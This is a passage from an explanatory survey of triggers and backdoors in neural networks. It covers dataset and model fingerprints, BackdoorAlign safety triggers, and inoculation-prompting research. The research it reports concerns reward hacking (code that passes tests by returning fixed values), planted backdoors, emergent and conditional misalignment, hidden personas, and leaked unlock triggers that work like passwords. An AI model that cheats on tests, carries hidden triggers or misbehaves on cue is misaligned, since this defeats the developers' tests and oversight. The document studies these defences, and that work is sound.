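2. For each key, the owner takes some photographs that already have the key's label and alters them slightly. The alterations make training on these photographs change a network's parameters in much the same direction as training on the key would.
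3. The owner publishes the dataset, including the altered photographs but not the keys.
4. To test a suspect, the owner sends it the keys and counts how often the key's label is among its ten highest-ranked answers.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an innocent model has a 1% chance of matching each key. The researchers altered 0.1% of the images and used ten keys. The table shows the average number of matches in four suspect models, all small vision transformers. The last column gives the probability that an innocent model would match at least that many keys, with the average rounded to the nearest whole number.

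| Network used to design the marks | Same image augmentation as the suspect? | Keys matched out of 10 | Probability if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Yes | 8.8 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Small vision transformer | No | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 1.0 | 0.096 |

The method is very convincing when the owner correctly guesses the stranger's training setup, but almost useless in the case shown in the last row. Bouaziz and colleagues report stronger evidence because they combine the results from four suspect models using a method that assumes the tests are independent. For the last row, this gives a p-value of about 0.016. But all four models were tested on the same ten keys, so a lucky match in one innocent model could easily recur in the others. Most owners also have only one suspect model to test.

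The researchers also generated 20 keys and kept the 10 that were easiest to plant. If networks were already more likely to predict those keys' labels, the true chance rate would be somewhat above 1%. The researchers did not test suspect networks trained on the marked data mixed with other data, which is probably the usual case.

Three standard methods for finding poisoned data flagged the altered photographs about as often as ordinary ones. But a clustering program grouped many of the altered ones together, so a determined thief might find them by inspecting whole clusters.

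Unlike an ordinary backdoor mark, this method does not teach a model to misclassify real photographs, because its keys are random pixels. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such planted errors as an inherent drawback of backdoor marks. *Domain Watermark* (2023) avoids them by instead teaching models to correctly classify altered images that ordinary models get wrong.

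More recent work extends dataset marks to new kinds of data. *X-Mark* (2026) marks medical images without changing their labels and uses the same kind of paired test as Li and colleagues. *HoneyImage* (2025) reports that its marks were better than every backdoor mark in its comparison at identifying models trained on skin images, and nearly as good as the best one on three other datasets. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts Bouaziz and colleagues' method to pretraining text, so that a language model learns a secret response it never saw during training.

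Thieves also have better methods for evading ownership tests. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes one and reports that it worked against 11 kinds of test. A thief could also generate a new dataset from the stolen one, a problem that *DIPBox* (2026) tries to address.

### Fingerprints in language models

Owners of language models can identify a copy by features it already shares with the original, such as similar parameters. They can also plant a fingerprint, usually a trigger that produces a fixed response. The response can be almost any text, so an accidental match is much less likely than with an image classifier that has ten classes.

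The main design choice is the trigger. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several types, including secret instructions and tokens the model rarely saw in training. Rare tokens are unlikely to occur by accident, but a thief can filter them out. *CTCC* (2025) makes the trigger harder to notice by spreading it over several turns of a conversation, so no single message contains it.

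*EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) invents an author, a novel and its protagonist, then edits the model's parameters so that it gives the protagonist's name when asked about the novel. The owner checks for this fingerprint with a single question. Wu and colleagues report that it is far more robust than a fingerprint added by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra parameters, and nearly as robust as one added by full fine-tuning. A single answer is good evidence only if the name is unusual, because language models often reuse the same names in fiction.

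*iSeal* (2025) encrypts its fingerprint with a secret key so that others cannot trigger it by guessing. On 100 samples, the method completely separated the fingerprinted models from the originals, which allows a verification rate of 100%. That test used unmodified copies, but a thief could also modify the model. *MEraser* (2025), which presents a way to erase fingerprints, argues that every existing design must trade off stealth and reliable verification.

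### The mark as a weakness

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that these marks are themselves shortcuts and make a model easier to fool. An attacker searching for a small change that fools the network can find one that works like the trigger, as with the trapdoors described earlier, but an ordinary mark has no detector to catch the attacker.

The argument is less obvious for Adi and colleagues' mark, whose 100 images share no pattern and have random labels. The network must memorise each one separately, so there is no single easy feature to exploit. Zhu and colleagues respond that memorising wrong answers also distorts the network. They search for one pattern δ that makes the network classify the mislabelled images correctly when subtracted from them, then add δ to new images to cause errors. An outsider could run this search only after the secret mislabelled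 images had leaked. Their more general attacks need only ordinary images and access to the model.

They report that marked models were much easier to fool than unmarked ones. They also argue that marks resist removal largely because they disturb the network's answers to similar inputs, so marks that are harder to remove do more damage.

One remedy is to generate realistic images that ordinary models misclassify and train the owner's model to classify them correctly. The mark is then an unusual ability instead of a planted error. But because the correct answers are no longer random, a better model might get them right without being a copy. An owner who uses this mark therefore depends heavily on control models.

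### Triggers for safe behaviour

A trigger can also switch on behaviour that the provider wants in everyday use. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted language model on their own data, and a customer can weaken the model's refusals by including harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called BackdoorAlign, in which the provider adds examples of refusals to the customer's data, each preceded by a secret prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the combined data. When the model is in use, the provider puts the same prompt before every request.

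Refusals without the prompt would conflict directly with the customer's examples. With the prompt, the model can learn both rules, as a backdoored classifier does. The defence does not work if customers can run the model themselves, because they can leave the prompt out. Another method uses a special prompt during training and then removes it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, built a benchmark for such triggers. They fine-tuned four open models on four tasks, each with 200 ordinary examples and 200 with a trigger in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). Depending on the task, the trigger was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, start its answers in a set style, give privileged medical answers or name its owner. The table shows how often the model did so with the trigger, then without it.

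| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 2% | 100%, 0% |
| Set style | 100%, 4% | 94%, 2% | 100%, 2% | 100%, 0% |
| Privileged answers | 100%, 0% | 82%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Stating the owner | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Planting the triggers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 took only 10 to 20 triggered examples per task, and a full training run on Llama 3.1 took about two and a half minutes. When the researchers trained all four triggers into one model, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 kept nearly perfect rates, but Gemma 2's trigger for privileged answers became much less reliable.

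The 0% rate in the first row could be worrying if the test questions without the trigger were also harmful. It would mean that the models no longer gave the trained refusals without the trigger, so a provider would depend on the trigger for safety that a model might otherwise have had all the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that the triggers did not reduce the models' general abilities, but their evidence is weak. On one language test with two possible answers, all 16 combinations of model and task scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the test could not have detected any damage. On a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, Qwen2.5 scored between 72% and 86% depending on the trigger it had learned.

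The triggers mostly survived further fine-tuning on general instructions. Fine-tuning on program code weakened some of them, and the refusal trigger was among the more sensitive in certain models. The researchers warn that training on new system prompts can also weaken the triggers' effect. These were routine updates, so the results do not measure how well the triggers would survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

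### When the secret leaks

The harm from a leaked trigger depends on what the trigger does. A thief who learns an ownership trigger can block queries that contain it or train the model to ignore it. If the trigger marks a dataset, someone could also add it to an innocent developer's training data to make that developer look like a thief. A timestamped commitment shows who chose the trigger first, but not how it got into a model.

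For BackdoorAlign, the damage from a leak depends mostly on when the secret prompt gets out. A customer who knows the prompt before fine-tuning can put it in front of harmful examples, which then compete directly with the provider's refusals. The provider can prevent this by choosing a new random prompt for each job after receiving the customer's data. A later leak would do less damage because the customer cannot stop the provider from adding the prompt, but it would matter if the customer could fine-tune the same model again.

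A trigger that unlocks restricted answers is the most dangerous kind to leak, because it works like a shared password. Anyone who learns it and can edit the system prompt gets access, and the owner may have to retrain the model to change it. Hiding the trigger in the system prompt offers limited protection, because users can sometimes get a language model to repeat that prompt. Li and colleagues tested how reliably their triggers worked, whether they lasted and whether they interfered with one another, but not what an attacker who knew them could do. They also didn't test whether a trigger would work from a user's message. If it did, a user who had learned the string could unlock the restricted answers by typing it.

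## Prompts that keep unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuned models

A provider using BackdoorAlign puts its secret prompt before every request, because the safe behaviour depends on it. In inoculation prompting, developers instead add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour while they fine-tune a model, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This is meant to help the model learn the useful parts of the training data without the unwanted behaviour.

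### Asking for the cheating

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to program, but the example solutions are written only to pass the tests. One task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and its only test checks that the function returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4. The example solution passes by returning 9 for every list. A model fine-tuned on many such solutions learns to cheat in the same way. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.

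Correcting every solution can be expensive. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) left the cheating solutions unchanged and added an instruction to each request, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", so that the cheating solution did what was requested. After training, the developer sends requests without the instruction.

They tried this by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on programming problems where every solution cheated. They ran the model's code on the visible test and two hidden ones. Inoculation prompting produced more correct solutions and less cheating than ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four prompts, the model did better than before fine-tuning, probably because cheating solutions still teach a model to write valid Python and follow a request. Unrelated instructions,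 such as not to write any C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use was not enough alone.

Another of their experiments used a shortcut like those in earlier sections. Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Saying the same about food or shoe size worked much less well. As with the repairs for Waterbirds, the developers had to know what the shortcut was, but here they could describe it in a sentence.

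The other two experiments tested flattery and rudeness. In the first, a small model learned arithmetic from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right, which also taught it to agree with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In the second, a model learned from about 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five inoculation prompts made its replies less toxic than a standard alternative, adding a safety instruction only when the model is in use.

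### Emergent misalignment

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in a paper from the same month with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest experiment, they used maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and wanted a model to learn only one of the two habits. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B showed each habit on other kinds of question when its system prompt asked it to be helpful and concise.

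| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model had never seen a capitalised English answer in this training. But the result depended on whether the test prompt asked for concise answers. Without that request, the model inoculated against Spanish used capitalised English only 35% of the time.

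Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In the original example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause models to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced these answers in all three cases. Without the prompt, the trained models still wrote insecure code or expressed odd tastes. The researchers intended this, since they were inoculating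 the models only against general malice.

The same idea worked against a planted backdoor. Half of 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger and insecure code, and the other half had neither. In every example, the researchers told the model that it was malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. Training with this description largely stopped the trigger from causing misaligned answers, even though the description didn't specify which token. Calling the model malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective, so a defender would still have to suspect a backdoor.

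In the most realistic test, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts at a task that score well. The models learned to reward hack and became more broadly misaligned. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team reported that inoculation prompting reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, and that the company had begun using the method to train its Claude models. The test prompts did not include the instruction used in training.

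### Why might it work?

One explanation is that the prompt already makes the behaviour likely. If a model cheats when asked to, its loss on a cheating solution that follows such a request is low from the start. As in the toy datasets, examples with a low loss hardly change the weights, so training on them does little to make the model cheat in general.

Wichers and colleagues express this as a formula. Let b be how strongly the training answers show a behaviour and a how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the inoculation prompt. If training makes the model match the data, the behaviour without the prompt changes by

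k·(b − a)

where k measures how well changes learned with the prompt carry over to requests without it. Suppose every solution cheats, so b is 100%, and the prompt makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time. With k = 1, cheating on ordinary requests rises by only 20 percentage points. With a neutral training prompt that produced no cheating, it would rise by 100.

This suggests that developers can choose a prompt with little compute by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four experiments, the correlation between this measure and how well the prompt worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also predicts that if a prompt brings out a wanted behaviour as well, it will keep the model from learning that too. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for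 playfulness during training kept the model from becoming playful, but also from becoming more empathetic, probably because playful answers tend to sound empathetic.

The other explanation is that the model does learn the behaviour, but only for requests with certain wording. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They found that if the same prompt is used throughout training, even an arbitrary one, the model may not show what it learned once that prompt is removed. This can suppress the wanted behaviour too. Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next restored the wanted behaviour, but also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. This suggests that the effect depends partly on the prompt's exact wording, not only on its meaning.

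On this second explanation, the inoculation prompt is a shortcut that developers plant and then remove. This interpretation fits the training data imperfectly. In a poisoned dataset, the trigger separates poisoned examples from clean ones, so a network needs it to fit both. Inoculation prompting usually adds the prompt to every example, so "always cheat" and "cheat when the prompt is present" fit equally well, just as location and shape did for the stars and moons. Something other than the data must therefore favour the second rule. An obvious candidate is the model's existing ability to follow instructions, which is the basis of the first explanation.

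In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, a model first learned to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, all with the Alice prompt. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so the Alice prompt had kept German from spreading. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. An arbitrary prompt therefore worked only after the model had linked it to the behaviour, as the first explanation predicts. However, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect in a similar experiment with capital letters.

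Wichers and colleagues' estimates of k also favour the first explanation. If a model had learned only to respond to the prompt's wording, k would be close to zero. Across 32 combinations of training answers, prompts and traits in GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1. But these were traits such as brevity and optimism, so the result may not hold for cheating or malice.

Other results fit the first explanation less well. None of the inoculation prompts made the original Qwen2-7B cheat, so by the formula they should not have helped, but they did. During fine-tuning, the model may have learned to connect the prompt with cheating. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on number lists from another model with a preference for owls. Such training can pass on the preference even though the lists never mention owls. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented this, but telling it that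 it loved birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the prompt's meaning.

Both explanations can be partly right, and how much each contributes probably varies with the model and the data. Under either one, the unwanted behaviour should return when someone uses the original inoculation prompt, because even a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may do what a prompt asks. A better test is whether the behaviour returns with harmless prompts that would not have produced it before fine-tuning.

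### Misbehaviour that returns with similar wording

Dubiński and colleagues ran this test with a dataset designed to give a model a hidden persona. It contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of the 90 answers is harmful by itself. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format, which becomes a trigger for the persona. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for it in that format.

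The researchers fine-tuned ten more models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name 1,000 times, using the unusual format and various system prompts. Without a system prompt, four models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the later tests.

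With the inoculation prompt restored, the remaining nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without inoculation. The persona also returned at substantial rates with harmless prompts, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. The models varied widely. When asked to be funny, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

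On general questions, the effect was similar but much smaller. Misaligned answers made up 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the prompt was restored. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known person of the 20th century might have given, worked much better, and the persona then returned only with very similar wording. The experiment shows that inoculation can leave a model with unexpected triggers, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

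Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment. A model seems safe in standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. They also found it in models trained on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' protective "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Those models gave misaligned answers when told, for example, to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not, so mere obedience to the prompt cannot explain the result. This is the best evidence that the models had partly learned to misbehave in response to certain cues.

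Fine-tuning without inoculation prompts can also produce misalignment that appears mainly with certain prompts. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations lowered the rate in the Python format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format.

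Some kinds of training leave weaker triggers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time if a different model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Related prompts had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers and reasoning, which may help explain the better results. But Anthropic's 75–90% figure comes from tests without the training prompt, so it does not show how much misbehaviour similar wording could bring back.

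### Adapters that developers throw away

If a model learns to connect misbehaviour with a prompt's wording, one solution is to bring out the misbehaviour without words. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this with LoRA adapters, small sets of add-on weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. The method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted behaviour.
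2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the data that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. Delete the first adapter and keep the second.

While the first adapter is attached, the model already shows the unwanted behaviour, so training pushes the second adapter less towards learning it. The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to collect examples of it. The decoy branch for image classifiers also absorbs something unwanted and is then deleted, but the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

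In one experiment, the mixed data consisted of dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 general chat examples that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it answered in French about as often. The first adapter's examples did not need to be about sports, and in other tests, examples matched to the task worked no better.

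Adapters can also suppress behaviours that no prompt brings out. The researchers trained a model on French answers, all encoded with a letter-shifting cipher it could not already use, and wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, but with adapters it learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

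To look for hidden triggers, Riché and colleagues gave the models system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, used its keywords in a harmless way or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds of prompt brought back unwanted behaviour in models trained with inoculation prompting. The basic adapter method added no triggers in the three main comparisons. An automated search in 20 ten-turn conversations with each model also found no harmful responses beyond those of the original model. The researchers describe this as weak evidence. They also chose the three comparisons because inoculation prompting was known to create triggers there, which probably exaggerates the difference between the methods.

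The basic method keeps less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues therefore tried two versions with gates, which learn when to reduce the first adapter's effect. The gates preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but some triggers returned, weakly in the simpler version and clearly in two of the three comparisons in the other version. Across nine experiments, the adapters balanced wanted and unwanted behaviour better on average than the alternatives, but the results are too uncertain to say by how much.

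The researchers also tested adapters that should not have worked. A frozen adapter with random weights had no effect, while one trained on an unrelated behaviour somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. This suggests that what a model learns can depend on an adapter, as it can on a prompt. Dependence on an adapter matters less, because users cannot type the missing adapter into a request.

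### Clean examples with varied prompts

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inoculation prompt but adds it to only some of the training examples. The method, stratified inoculation prompting, requires a few clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These get varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the rest get the inoculation prompt. Always misbehaving therefore no longer fits every example, as it does in ordinary inoculation prompting. Some of the varied prompts negate the inoculation prompt, which gives the model evidence against responding to keywords alone.

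In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In a run with 10,000 places, 500 different clean examples would each appear five times and fill 2,500 places. The other 7,500 would contain examples with both behaviours.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested their method on six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviours, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary inoculation prompting, it reduced unwanted behaviour under harmless prompts in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average. In the three cases involving harmful advice, it also reduced emergent misalignment. But across all the harmless prompts, unwanted behaviour remained more common than in models trained entirely on clean data.

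Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the full method's benefit. When the researchers repeated them as often but used the inoculation prompt on every example, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation prompting but worse than with the full method. Repetition is still useful when clean data are scarce. With repetition, 5% clean examples suppressed unwanted behaviour about as well as 25% or 50% distinct clean examples did without it.

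A developer has to choose the clean examples carefully. Treating a bad example as clean links the unwanted behaviour to harmless prompts, and this substantially increased misbehaviour. Adding the inoculation prompt to a clean example did little damage, so it is safer to leave doubtful cases out of the clean set. The researchers introduced both kinds of error at random into data they had already sorted. A real classifier might repeatedly miss one subtle kind of bad example, which could do more harm.

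The unwanted behaviour also remains available to anyone who asks for it explicitly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit this. The first replaces some of the bad answers that follow the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and replacing half of them roughly halved the behaviour that the prompt produced. The second adds a condition to the inoculation prompt in the bad examples, saying that it applies only when a certain password is present, while some clean examples get a wrong password or none. The behaviour then appeared mostly with the correct password, which a provider could remove from users' messages. They did not search systematically for other prompts that might bypass these measures.

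### An invented word for misbehaviour

An inoculation prompt made of ordinary words will always resemble some harmless prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by adding an invented word to the model's vocabulary as a new token. A new word means nothing to the model, so it cannot yet account for bad behaviour. The researchers therefore taught the model a meaning for it during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer can also prevent the model from writing the word.

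The researchers started with a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on 300 million tokens of artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special research mode, named by the new word, but are safe elsewhere. They then trained it on another 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text and taught it to hold conversations. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode. In some versions, the answers were also in a particular style, such as German or Shakespearean English, which the researchers wanted the model to keep.

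Outside the special mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The styles mostly carried over. But ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 versions of the prompt, prevented risky advice better, did about as well on broader misalignment and preserved the styles better overall.

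The invented word did not prevent leaks either. The unwanted behaviour still appeared when the researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, without using the invented word.

| System prompt at test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
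| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Including the word "quarantine" in the prompt removed the protection against risky advice. None of these prompts had produced more than 2% misalignment before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model learned to respond to them during that training. The documents gave the new word its meaning by describing a controlled research setting, so words with a similar meaning can also act as triggers.

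To test how much the documents' content mattered, O'Brien and colleagues wrote versions in which the special mode was harmless, including one where the AI related every question to baking. These versions also reduced misalignment, by about 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 for broader misalignment, but less than documents about unsafe behaviour did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning to tie the unwanted behaviour to a distinctive context, whatever that context is.

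The method was also hard to adjust. In a separate series of runs, increasing the artificial documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. With the same settings, the method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but not risky advice.

The researchers also tested midtraining with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model only for giving dangerous advice, midtraining on documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour kept misalignment low outside the special mode in every run, while ordinary inoculation prompting did not. When they also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, such as ending every sentence with a given word, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better. The midtrained models had learned to associate misbehaviour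 with the formatting instructions, and became more misaligned when test questions included similar instructions.
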